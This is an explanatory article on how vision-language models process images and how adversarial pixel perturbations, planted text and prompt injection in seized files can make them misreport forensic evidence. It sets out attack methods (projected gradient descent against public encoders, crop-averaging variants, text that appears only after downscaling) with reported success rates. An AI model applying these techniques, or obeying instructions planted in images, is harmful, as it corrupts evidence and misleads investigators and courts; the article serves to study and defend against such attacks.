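# Images that deceive multimodal AI models, and the reliability of AI-generated forensic evidence

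## How AI models read images and where they enter forensic work

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can ask it to read a sign or count the people in a photograph. Investigators have begun to try these models on seized phones and computers, which often hold more pictures and messages than anyone has time to look through. AI-generated forensic evidence is a broader category that covers any image, label, score, report or conclusion produced by an AI system and used in an investigation or court case.

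Such evidence can be wrong because a model misreads a picture, sometimes because someone deliberately caused the error, or because a generative tool adds something the camera didn't record. Understanding these problems requires some knowledge of how models process photographs and how forensic laboratories examine phones.

### One photograph, from pixels to answer

Suppose an examiner gives a model a photograph of a parked car, 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, and asks for the number plate. The file contains a grid of colour values, called pixels, and metadata such as the time and place of the shot. *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, states that Claude receives no metadata from images. OpenAI says its own models do not process metadata or original file names. The model therefore answers without the time and coordinates unless other software extracts them and supplies them as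 text.

Many services then shrink the picture. Claude divides an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and its newer models accept at most 4,784 patches, so Anthropic's software reduces this photograph to 2,576 by 1,449 pixels, about 45% of the original pixel count. For older Claude models, it reduces the photograph to 1,456 by 819 pixels, about 14%. A plate that was 100 pixels wide shrinks to 67 pixels, or two to three patches, for the newer models and to 38 pixels for the older ones. Ordinary documents can shrink too. Under the older models' lower limit, an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels is reduced to 924 by 1,307, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would by default use the "original" detail setting and take the car photograph at full size, as 8,160 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, but the "high" setting limits it to 2,500 patches. The legibility of a plate can therefore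 depend on a setting that nobody recorded.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a general account of the field, describes models with a modular design, in which a fusion mechanism lets a language model use visual embeddings. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, lists their modules as a vision encoder, a small "merger" and a large language model.

The vision encoder turns each patch into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents what the patch contains. Patches with similar contents get similar embeddings. An embedding may lose the difference between an 8 and a B, because what it keeps depends on what the encoder learned to tell apart, often by matching pictures to captions. Attackers can exploit the encoder with an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misreads it while a person notices little or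 nothing. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) explains that encoders inherit the weaknesses of older image classifiers, so such an input can make them pass a false description to every later stage of processing.

The merger, also called a connector, then converts the encoder's output into the format the language model uses for words, and usually condenses it. Qwen3-VL combines each block of four visual features into one visual token, the unit the language model works on. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patch representations and then into only 256 visual tokens. Gu, Sie and colleagues trained models to discard 80% of those tokens to save computing time, and the models kept 90 to 96% of their usual score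 on reading charts and text in photographs. That is a good result for a shopping app, but a concern in forensic work if the discarded tokens held the license plate.

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods to measure how much image information the connector loses in three open models. The first compares each image's nearest neighbours among the encoder's embeddings with its nearest neighbours after the connector. The highest overlap for any model was 61.6%, and Qwen2.5-VL kept only about a tenth of the neighbours. Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean worse embeddings, however. Qwen2.5-VL's were better for finding similar bird photographs after the connector than before it, while the other two models' got worse. The second method is more informative. The researchers trained a larger network to rebuild the encoder's output from the connector's output, patch by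 patch, and found that poor reconstruction of patches predicted where the models would struggle. When asked for the fifth number in one photograph, LLaVA answered "18", and several patches containing the true answer were among those poorly reconstructed.

The visual tokens now join the words of the question, and the language model handles them, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it in describing an earlier Qwen model, like the embedding of any other token. In simplified form, the chain that Li and colleagues set out is:

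answer = LM(connector(encoder(image)), question)

The language model receives only what the connector passes on, so it cannot recheck a character in the photograph unless someone supplies a new crop. In Gemma 3, the representation of the image also cannot depend on a question that comes after it, so the model has already represented the car before it processes the word "plate".

### When prior knowledge replaces the picture

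The language model has also learned from text what the world is usually like, and it can answer from that instead of from the image. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair was normal and the other showed an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the unusual ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but each of their answers was a majority vote of 25 annotators, which overstates how well one person would do. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on the unusual images.

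Alzahrani and colleagues also found that models gave the usual count in 64 to 67% of cases where a part was missing, but in only 22 to 36% where there was an extra one, so a missing part is less likely to be reported. The models still held some of the correct information internally but attended too little to the parts they had to count, so better cameras would not fix the problem. Warning the models that images might be altered raised their average score only to 53.8%, and letting four of them reason at length before answering added about four points.

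Models may even describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from late 2025 questions about images without supplying the images. Averaged over 20 subject areas, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The invented details included specific car number plates. If an upload fails without an error message, a model can therefore give a fluent answer about a car in a photo it never received, and the wording would not reveal the failure.

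Those models are a year old, but the cause lies in how developers train this kind of system. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that training data never include examples with the image missing, and that a model that ignores the image does almost as well on the standard training objective as one that uses it. For 46% of the questions across ten fields, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by anywhere from about one percentage point to 77, depending on the field. A high test score is therefore weak evidence that a model is using the image, especially in fields where the image adds little accuracy.

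### A seized phone, from the scene to the courtroom

Most procedures for handling a phone in an investigation predate the use of AI and are meant to keep the evidence as it was found. *Best Practices for Mobile Device Evidence Collection & Preservation Handling and Acquisition* (2025), from SWGDE, a working group that writes guidance on digital evidence, recommends putting the phone in a signal-blocking bag or similar container so that nobody can wipe it remotely. It also requires a chain of custody, a record of everyone who takes possession of the phone and when.

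The next step is acquisition, which means copying the data off the device. For some storage media, an examiner can use a write blocker, which allows data to be read but not written. SWGDE notes that this isn't possible with phones, because the phone has to take part in the exchange. The examiner may need to install a small program or gain deeper access to the operating system. Either can leave traces on the phone, so examiners are told to take notes as they work.

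The examiner then computes a hash of the acquired data, a short value calculated from the whole content of a file. Any later change to the file will give a different value. NIST, the US standards agency, explained this practice in its 2014 *Guidelines on Mobile Device Forensics* and noted a complication that SWGDE still repeats. A phone is always active, and its clock alone changes the data, so two acquisitions made back to back will have different overall hashes, though individual files such as photographs generally keep theirs. A mismatch between two full extractions is therefore not in itself a sign of tampering.

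After hashing and storing the original data, investigators work on a copy. They examine it by recovering deleted or hidden material, reducing the volume of data and sorting what remains, then analyze the results to work out what they show. *Scout* (Murtuza, 2025) describes a widely used version of this process in which investigators check hashes at every step and finish with a report for the court.

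AI enters forensic work after the evidence has been acquired. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles by how much the model does alone. In the role with the least autonomy, the model turns an examiner's plain-language request into commands for existing forensic software. It can also summarise and filter large collections, or interpret content, for instance by describing images or building a timeline. In the role with the most autonomy, it works as an agent that plans an analysis and runs the tools itself with little supervision. Murtuza's Scout is a prototype for filtering. It sends text to language models, and pictures and video to models that can read them, then suggests which files a human investigator should check first.

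| Use of AI | Stage | What the examiner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Examination | A shortlist, and a larger pile that may go unread |
| Image labels | Examination | Searchable tags such as "car" or "weapon" |
| Enhancement | Examination or analysis | A new image that looks sharper than the original |
| Autonomous analysis | Examination through to report | Findings, and the results of any actions the agent took |
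| Report drafting | Report | Text that others will rely on |

Errors in triage can be harder to catch than wrong labels, although triage looks like the mildest entry in the table. An examiner can compare a wrong label with the photograph, but may not look again at a photograph left off the shortlist. The risk in drafting is that an error survives into the report. As Breitinger and colleagues observe, everyone relies on the report in the end, so such an error does as much damage as one made during the analysis.

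### What a matching hash proves

If the hash of a photograph in court matches the hash taken when it was acquired, the photograph has not changed in between. The match does not show whether anyone edited the photograph before then. If the phone's owner edited it in May and the police hashed the edited version in June, the hashes will still match in court.

A matching hash also does not show that a model read the file correctly. The model may not have read that file at all, because a service that shrinks an image creates a new set of pixels that the hash does not describe. Unless someone keeps the smaller version, nobody can later inspect what the model received. The original hash does not describe an enhanced image either. A laboratory can hash the enhanced version, but that hash only shows that the image has not changed since the tool produced it.

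### Three failures that are easy to confuse

The parked car can mislead an investigation in three ways. A hash will not detect any of them if the problem existed before the hash was computed or arises in a derived copy.

Someone can alter a genuine photograph, with small pixel changes or planted text, and cause a model to report something that a person looking at the same picture would not. Looking carefully at the photograph may be enough for a person to spot the model's error, even if the alteration itself is invisible.

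**A tool added detail to a genuine image.** This can happen without any intent to deceive. The license plate was blurred, so an examiner ran the photograph through generative enhancement, which predicts plausible detail instead of recovering recorded detail. Human review is a poor safeguard because the plate in the new picture is clear to people and models alike. The remedy is to check whether the original shows those characters.

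**Someone offers a fabricated image as real.** A model may accurately describe a car in the picture, but the description is still false as an account of events because there was no car. Investigators have to establish where the file came from, using provenance records (signed information about how a file was made and edited) and ordinary investigative work. Asking the model is no substitute. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated.

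### The perception gap

Suppose a PDF on the seized phone contains a sentence in white letters on a white page. An examiner who opens it sees a blank page. Text-extraction software ignores colour and copies the sentence, and a model given the extracted text reads it like any other sentence. Breitinger and colleagues use the term "perception gap" for this difference between what a software tool, a person and a model perceive in the same file.

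A person can also read text that a model cannot, such as a page of writing saved as a picture when the model accepts only text. What each can read depends on the tools used as much as on the file. An examiner who checks the extracted text in a forensic program such as Autopsy, instead of opening the PDF in a viewer, will find the white sentence immediately.

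## Small pixel changes that make a model see a different image

Someone can change almost every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice, so that a vision-language model describes a beach where a person sees a car park. This leaves an examiner much less to find than a white sentence in a PDF does, because the file contains no hidden text and the model's answer is as fluent as any other.

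Researchers have known about adversarial examples for more than a decade, mostly from demonstrations such as one in which a classifier labelled a panda as a gibbon. Critics reasonably asked what harm such errors did. The harm is clearer now that people ask models what a photograph shows and act on the answer.

### One picture for people, another for the model

The attacker starts with a source image, which people will look at, and a target image, whose description the attacker wants from the model. Suppose the owner of the seized phone wants to keep a photograph of a car park out of the results of a search for vehicles. The car park is the source, and an empty beach could be the target. The attacker alters the colour values of the source until its embedding is close to that of the beach.

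The alteration must stay within a perturbation budget, the most that any colour value may change. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most eight steps, about 3% of the scale.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the encoders inside their commercial models, so an attacker can't compute embeddings with them. Attackers usually use public encoders instead, such as the CLIP family, which learned to match pictures with captions. The attacker uses these to create the altered picture and hopes the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed model.

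Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, use the standard form of this problem. With s for the source, t for the target, x for the altered picture, f₁ to fₖ for the public encoders and ε for the budget, it is:

maximise over x: cos(f₁(x), f₁(t)) + … + cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(t))

subject to: |xₚ − sₚ| ≤ ε for every colour value p

Here cos is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Summing over several encoders makes the change more likely to fool one the attacker has never inspected, because a change that fools a single encoder may exploit a quirk of that encoder alone.

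The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent. Software computes the gradient, which lists how much the total similarity would change if each colour value were raised slightly. It then nudges every value in the direction that helps. If a nudge takes a value outside the budget, the software moves it back to the nearest permitted value. This step is the "projection". The best direction changes as the picture does, so the software computes a new gradient and repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times. Attackers usually crop or resize the picture at random during this process so that the result doesn't depend on one exact alignment of pixels.

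### Why such small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the basic explanation. Tiny effects from a very large number of pixels add up to a large one if they all push the same way.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for public encoders, has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. An encoder much simpler than any real one might multiply each input by a fixed weight, either +0.01 or −0.01, and add up the results to get a single number. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so the budget of 8/255 is about 0.031.

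An attacker who knows the weights raises each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change now pushes the output upward:

150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down. Most of the changes cancel, and the typical remainder grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

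√150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12

The coordinated changes move the model's output 388 times as far as random changes of the same size per pixel. This is why ordinary camera noise, which may alter the pixels just as much, rarely causes a model to label a car park as a beach.

A real embedding has hundreds of outputs, and the attacker must steer them all with one set of changes. This greatly weakens the effect, but it can still be large. If the simple encoder had 512 outputs with unrelated weights, changing each value by at most 8/255 of the scale, or about 3%, could still push every output by about 1.7 in whichever direction the attacker chose. Replacing one picture of random static with another would typically move each output by about the same amount, 1.6.

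Real encoders are nonlinear, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. Attackers therefore have to find the right changes in many small steps rather than in a single calculation.

### Tests on six widely used models

Zhang and colleagues used this old method without refinements to see how well the simplest attack would work against the models of early 2026. They chose sources and targets by hand and mostly limited the perturbation to 8/255.

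They planned each attack by imagining a "perception oracle", an idealised attacker with complete control over what the model perceives. The model still answers truthfully, but about the wrong picture, so the attacker can't produce every lie. If a user asks "who died today?", no substitute picture will make an honest model with access to the news name a living person. But an attacker who also controls the question can get close. For example, they can alter an image of a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death so that the model sees a photograph of Elon Musk, then ask "who is it?" The model names Musk, and anyone reading the exchange next to the headline would wrongly conclude that he has died.

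The table gives the results of their three main tests for an investigator's purposes.

| Model | Historical photographs judged fake | Named the intended person | Failed to name the real person | Called an unsafe drug safe in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% (3 Pro Image Preview) | 22.2% (3.1 Pro) | 84.4% (3.1 Pro) | No, gave a correct warning (3.1 Pro) |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% | 5 of 5 |
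| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | Declines to name people | Declines to name people | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Declines to name people | Declines to name people | 5 of 5 |

For the first test, the team altered eight photographs of well-documented events, from the Apollo 11 moon landing to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They shifted each one toward the phrase "fake news" instead of toward another picture, which works because CLIP embeds text and pictures in the same space. They then asked each model five times whether each photograph was authentic, for a total of 40 trials per model.

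Zhang and colleagues write that every model except Claude Opus 4.6 failed in the majority of cases, but their table gives Qwen 3.6 Plus a failure rate of 47.5%, or 19 of 40. The table also has no figures for the unaltered photographs, so it's hard to tell how many of the failures at the lower end were ordinary mistakes. For seven of the eight photographs, every model called the picture fake at least once in five attempts. Different answers to a repeated question are therefore a warning sign for an examiner, though repetition would not have helped with Gemini, which was wrong every time.

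The second test used photographs of ten public figures. The team altered each photograph toward each of the other nine people, making 90 pictures, and asked the four models that will name people in photographs who was in them. Hiding a person's identity was much easier than making a model name the chosen other person. That succeeded 22 to 54% of the time and depended heavily on whether the two people shared attributes such as gender and race. In an investigation, a suspect could therefore keep a face out of a search more easily than frame a chosen person. The success rate for framing is still high for someone who can prepare several versions of a picture and keep the one that works.

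A reverse image search may not expose the alteration. When Zhang and colleagues ran an altered photograph of Donald Trump through Google's image search, it returned results about Elon Musk. Google, Yandex and Bing all returned only generic results for an altered photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy. These services also use software to compare pictures, so they can fail on the same file for the same reason as a model, and their agreement with the model isn't independent confirmation.

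The third test altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, to make models see a prenatal supplement. Five models said in all five attempts that the drug was safe to take during pregnancy. But the test used only one photograph, and the team had to raise the limit on how much each pixel could change to 32/255, about 13% of the scale and four times the limit they used elsewhere. The result shows that the failure can happen on a question where the answer matters, but not how often it would happen with other medicines.

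Several research teams have also found that this kind of alteration can get prohibited pictures past automated content filters.

Zhang and colleagues call their success rates strict lower bounds because a real attacker could test variants privately before using one. That is fair for a patient attacker with access to the model. But they hand-picked their pairs of photographs and targets, so someone who altered a random photograph toward a random target would probably succeed less often.

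### What can give the attack away

The attack on the drug image needed larger pixel changes because the packaging carries text. Current models read text well, and the words on the box did not match what the altered picture was meant to show. For the same reason, the attack failed on every model when Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article.

Text in an image does not fully protect against these changes. The team also altered a whole screenshot, words included, of an article whose headline named the right person. All the models except Llama 4 Maverick then named Elon Musk in every attempt. In a similar test, however, the model gave the correct name from the headline when asked what the article said about the person. Chat screenshots and scanned documents should therefore be harder to falsify in this way than ordinary photographs, especially when the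 model is asked specifically about the words.

A model's long answer can reveal what the attacker wanted it to see. In one test, the team altered a photograph of worn-out, unbranded shoes to make a model see Nike Air Jordans, and Grok recommended them over new shoes while calling them Air Jordans. A user who could see the photograph would notice the error. An attacker who controls the question can ask for a one-sentence answer, which removed the clue in another test. In most forensic work, the examiner controls the question and can ask for a full description before a conclusion. Yes-or-no questions are the worst choice, but bulk searches of seized photographs tend to depend on them.

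Even at 4/255 or 8/255, attacks on CLIP encoders tend to leave faint shapes that an attentive person may notice in a high-resolution picture. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these shapes may partly explain why the attacks transfer so well. If the altered picture contains a very faint sketch of the target, it is less surprising that encoders with different training all respond to it.

### Stronger attacks and newer models

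Later researchers often compare their attacks with M-Attack, which Zhaoyi Li, Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025. In each round, M-Attack adjusts the source image so that a random crop of it more closely matches a random crop of the target image. The altered image therefore takes on details of the target as well as its general theme. Li, Zhao and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

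In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, an overlapping team (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness in the method. Two successive crops can share most of their pixels and still produce gradients with a cosine similarity near zero, so each step does little to reinforce the one before. They attribute much of this to the fixed grid that the encoders use to cut a picture into patches. Shifting the crop by a few pixels slightly changes the contents of every patch, and the gradient changes completely.

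Their successor, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from several crops before each step. Let σ² be the variance of one crop's gradient around the useful direction, and ρ the average correlation between the errors of different crops. Averaging K crops leaves a variance of at most:

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρσ²

If the errors are nearly unrelated, ρ is close to zero and ten crops reduce the variance to about a tenth. M-Attack-V2 also adds a few pictures similar to the target. In the car park example, these would be pictures of other beaches, which move the source toward beaches in general instead of toward the details peculiar to one photograph.

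Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on commercial models, including the GPT-6 family, using 100 pairs of pictures. The victim model described the altered picture and the target, and another model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more counted as a success.

| Model | M-Attack, 16/255 | M-Attack-V2, 16/255 | M-Attack, 8/255 | M-Attack-V2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
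| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 23% | 44% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 18% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 12% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 47% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 75% | 98% |

These percentages are less exact than they look. Elsewhere, the same paper reports a 58% success rate for M-Attack-V2 against GPT-6 Luna at 16/255, not 76%. With 1,000 pairs, its rates against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol fell to 53% and 52%, though it still beat the older attacks. An attack can also count as a success when the model's description only partly matches the target image. The researchers had people list keywords for each target, and only 20% of GPT-6 Astra's descriptions matched all of them. It is therefore much easier to make a model miss what the original image shows than to make it describe the target in detail.

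Newer models are not consistently safer. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against GPT-5 in 96 to 100% of cases, depending on how long the model reasoned, and against GPT-6 Astra in 60%. Its success rate against Anthropic's models rose from 67% for Claude 3.7 to 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao and colleagues used a different judge model for the older tests, but that seems unlikely to explain why the rate fell for GPT models and rose for Claude models.

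They also checked whether people notice the alterations. Participants looked at 50 pictures, half altered, and marked each as altered or clean. They caught 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. The participants knew what they were looking for, but an examiner scrolling through a seized photo library would not.

### Why the success rates disagree

Other teams have run the same attacks and obtained very different success rates. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, found that M-Attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 9% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, found that M-Attack succeeded 43% of the time against a model they list as Claude 4.6, citing the documentation for Sonnet 4.6.

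Different definitions of success can't explain that gap, because the stricter test produced the higher rate. Nie and colleagues required a similarity score above 0.5, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy accepted 0.3. The gap might come from the teams' different sets of public encoders, or from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy shrinking all their pictures to 224 by 224 pixels. The automatic scoring is probably not the main problem, since human judgments matched the automatic scores on 93.7% of 300 samples in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's check.

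A later attack by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 64%, without querying Claude beforehand. They covered up parts of each source picture and recorded how an open model's description changed, which showed them which regions mattered most. They then concentrated the alterations there. With 121 queries per picture to Claude itself, they reached 70%. A developer who finds a model robust to an older attack therefore learns little about whether it can resist newer ones.

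Nie and colleagues' O-Attack had an average success rate of 77% across ten commercial models at a pixel-change budget of 16/255, compared with 66% for M-Attack-V2 and 36% for M-Attack. On the six models they tested at several budgets, halving the budget to 8/255 reduced O-Attack's success rate from 81% to 48% and M-Attack-V2's from 69% to 33%. The budget is therefore probably the first thing to check in any headline about these attacks.

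Nie and colleagues also asked ordinary questions about altered pictures instead of requesting a description. Average accuracy across six models dropped from 61% to 16%, so an examiner can't avoid the attack just by asking a question the attacker didn't anticipate. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.5 gave the attacker's answer for 64% of pictures without reasoning and for 70% with high reasoning effort. Extra reasoning still starts from whatever the connector passed on. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 sometimes detected odd marks in a picture and zoomed in on them, but still described the target.

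*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent tests, from November 2026. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a success threshold of 0.5, the strongest attack succeeded against GPT-6.1 Sol in 37% of cases, Gemini 4 Argon in 51% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 72%. The rates dropped to 17%, 36% and 50% on ObjectNet, a collection of photos of household objects taken at odd angles in people's homes. These photos are more like the ones on a phone than the tidier images researchers normally use, so the lower rates may be the better guide for forensic work. On six open models, the best success rate with three public encoders fell from 69% to 25% when the budget was halved to 8/255.

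That last figure is not directly comparable with the higher one Zhang and colleagues achieved at 8/255 with a simpler method, because they selected their pictures by hand, ran the optimisation for far longer and defined success differently.

The time each alteration takes has so far limited how many pictures one person could alter. Nie and colleagues timed M-Attack-V2 at about 283 seconds per picture on one consumer graphics card, or more than a month for a library of 10,000 photographs. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network, SPARK, that produces the alteration directly and needs about 1/150 of the computation of a comparable attack. On its own, it succeeded on 53% of familiar kinds of picture across the six open models, and on 20% of the ObjectNet pictures. Even a 20% success rate across a large library, with so little computation, may be useful to a suspect who wants a search to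 miss some of the evidence.

An altered photograph doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead investigators. Shahgir and colleagues list several protective uses of the same technique, including defeating facial recognition and keeping pictures out of AI training data. Someone may have run their photo library through a privacy tool years before any police investigation.

### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

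In 2025, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. They optimised images to make open models comply with requests they would normally refuse, then tried the images on other models, using more than 40 models in all. The images worked well on the models used to make them but hardly at all on others, even when two models had the same vision encoder or the same language model. The exceptions were closely related models, such as two versions of one model saved at different points in its training.

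Zhang and colleagues think the attacker's goal explains why these pixel changes transfer to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 when pixel changes meant to jailbreak a model transfer so badly. Any useful encoder must give pictures of beaches similar embeddings, so an attack that imitates a beach exploits something all encoders have in common. A jailbreak has to produce a particular response from a particular language model, and language models may have nothing similar in common for it to exploit.

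In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, also from 2025, Gupta and colleagues developed a more general explanation. They distinguished attacks on the data that all models share from attacks on the numbers inside one model. Two networks can give identical outputs for every input but arrange their internal numbers differently. A changed input affects both networks' outputs in the same way. But a harmful change designed for the first network's internal numbers will generally have a different effect on the second, because those numbers mean something different there. The researchers proved this for a simple case and built internal attacks on image classifiers and language models that worked on the model under attack but failed on others.

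On this account, an image jailbreak acts through the visual tokens that the connector passes to the language model. Different models can receive the same image, but each has its own code for those tokens. Gupta and colleagues found that these attacks could transfer between two models whose codes were similar enough, which fits the exceptions that Schaeffer and colleagues had found among closely related models.

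M-Attack and its successors are a possible objection to this explanation because they optimise embeddings, which are also internal numbers. The explanation still holds if different encoders arrange pictures in similar ways, and there is some evidence that they do. Nie and colleagues gave the same 1,000 pictures to public CLIP encoders and to the encoders of two open vision-language models, then compared how each arranged the pictures relative to one another. The arrangements were similar in the later layers, and for some pairs of encoders they were more similar just before the final layer than at it. O-Attack exploits those layers. When the researchers amplified its changes, recognisable outlines of the target appeared, much like the faint shapes that Zhang and colleagues described.

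I would call this a plausible reconciliation rather than an established one.

Outsiders can't inspect the encoders inside GPT-6 or Claude, so for commercial models they infer the similarity from the attacks that succeed. The tests on those models also measured whether they misread a picture, and a high rate of misreading isn't evidence that invisible changes could make them follow an attacker's orders. An attacker who wants that can more easily write the orders into the picture as words.

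## Text planted in images and seized files

Words in a picture can mislead a model by making a false claim that the model treats as true, or by giving an instruction that it follows. For example, a photograph of a real pistol might include a card reading "replica", or a line telling the model to leave the photograph out of its report. Security researchers call the second kind of attack prompt injection. The attacker places an instruction in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as if its user had given it.

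Jain and colleagues trace prompt injection to the same ability to follow instructions that makes these models useful. The user's request and the words in the picture both reach the language model as tokens, with no reliable marker of which ones carry authority. Breitinger and colleagues point out that language models lack the built-in separation between commands and data that database software can enforce. Safety training only makes a model less likely to treat data as a command.

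Neither kind of attack requires public encoders or a graphics card. A pen and a sticky note can be enough.

### False labels

In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that a handwritten label could make CLIP identify an object by the label instead of its appearance. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) tests the same attack on household robots and repeats Goh and colleagues' description of the behaviour as "reading first, looking later". *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) locates parts of CLIP-type encoders that respond disproportionately to the meaning of words. Adjusting those parts made several vision-language models more resistant to the attack, so the encoder causes at least part of the problem.

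For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues photographed everyday objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". They took 1,162 of these pictures and asked models to choose between the object and the word. With the writing covered up, every vision-language model scored at least 97%. With the writing visible, Gemma 3 12B fell to 52%, which is about chance. Claude Sonnet 4 fell only to 91% and GPT-4o to 97%, and both models are now old. Offering the false word as one of only two answers probably made mistakes more likely than an open question would have.

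A larger language model can partly make up for a weak encoder. The LLaVA models tested all use the same CLIP encoder, which on its own chose the right object only 34% of the time. The LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters reached 58%, and the one with 34 billion reached 85%. The embedding must still have contained information about the object, and the largest model made better use of it. But Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4B version, so larger models don't always do better.

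Making misleading text harder to read doesn't help much. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) altered only the misleading text in 600 pictures. Two small open models answered 57% of questions correctly with the original text in place, compared with 89% on the clean pictures. Blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font, raised accuracy only to 65%, while removing or changing its meaning raised it to 87%. The study also found that text had little influence if it was unrelated to the question. This offers little protection in an investigation, because a suspect can guess many of the questions. For example, someone with photographs of guns can expect investigators to search for guns.

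On-screen text can also mislead models about videos. Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, built a benchmark of 6,057 samples to test what happens when on-screen text contradicts the scene. In one example, a person was securing wooden beams, but a model followed the caption and reported someone cutting metal. Phones hold many clips that strangers captioned before the owner saved them, so a wrong caption could mislead a model even if the suspect never planned it.

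The misleading words may also sit next to the picture, in a message or a note in the same folder. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, studied how models choose when a text passage and an image support different answers. They found that a simple sum predicts the choice fairly well:

s = β₁ × (evidence from the text) + β₂ × (evidence from the image) + prior

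Here s is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the text's answer. Evidence for the text's answer counts as positive and evidence for the image's answer as negative. The prior is the model's leaning before it receives the text or the image, and the weights β₁ and β₂ measure how much a particular model relies on each source.

Suppose both weights are 1, the prior is 0, and a note contributes +3. A sharp photograph that contradicts the note might contribute −4. The sum is −1, which gives the note's answer a 27% chance. If blur weakens the photograph's contribution to −1, the sum becomes +2 and the chance rises to 88%. If the model never receives the photograph, the sum is +3 and the chance is 95%.

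Barua and colleagues fitted the formula to four small open models using cases where they had degraded only the text or only the image. It accounted for 69 to 86% of the variation in cases where they had degraded both. The text often supplied the stronger evidence, so the models could follow the text without being biased toward it. Mild blur in scanned documents was enough to switch one model from the image's answer to the text's. A planted note should therefore work best against dark, compressed or shrunken photographs, which are common on phones.

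### Words that a person and a model read differently

An examiner can see a sticky note, so a careful attacker would prefer words that only the model reads. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) list two examples from earlier research in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*: faint text in screenshots that an AI browser processed, and instructions that become visible only after software shrinks the picture. The second method is a problem for forensic work because many services shrink pictures before the model receives them. The model could then read words that an examiner might not find in the original at any magnification.

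People can also read text that models miss. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 pictures, each with two overlapping texts, one drawn in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten participants read both texts correctly in 96% of the pictures. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, usually read the outlined text but got the shaded text right at most 1% of the time. Detailed instructions on where to look didn't help. Some models responded by inventing a second text, so an examiner who asks a model to find hidden text may get text that isn't in the image.

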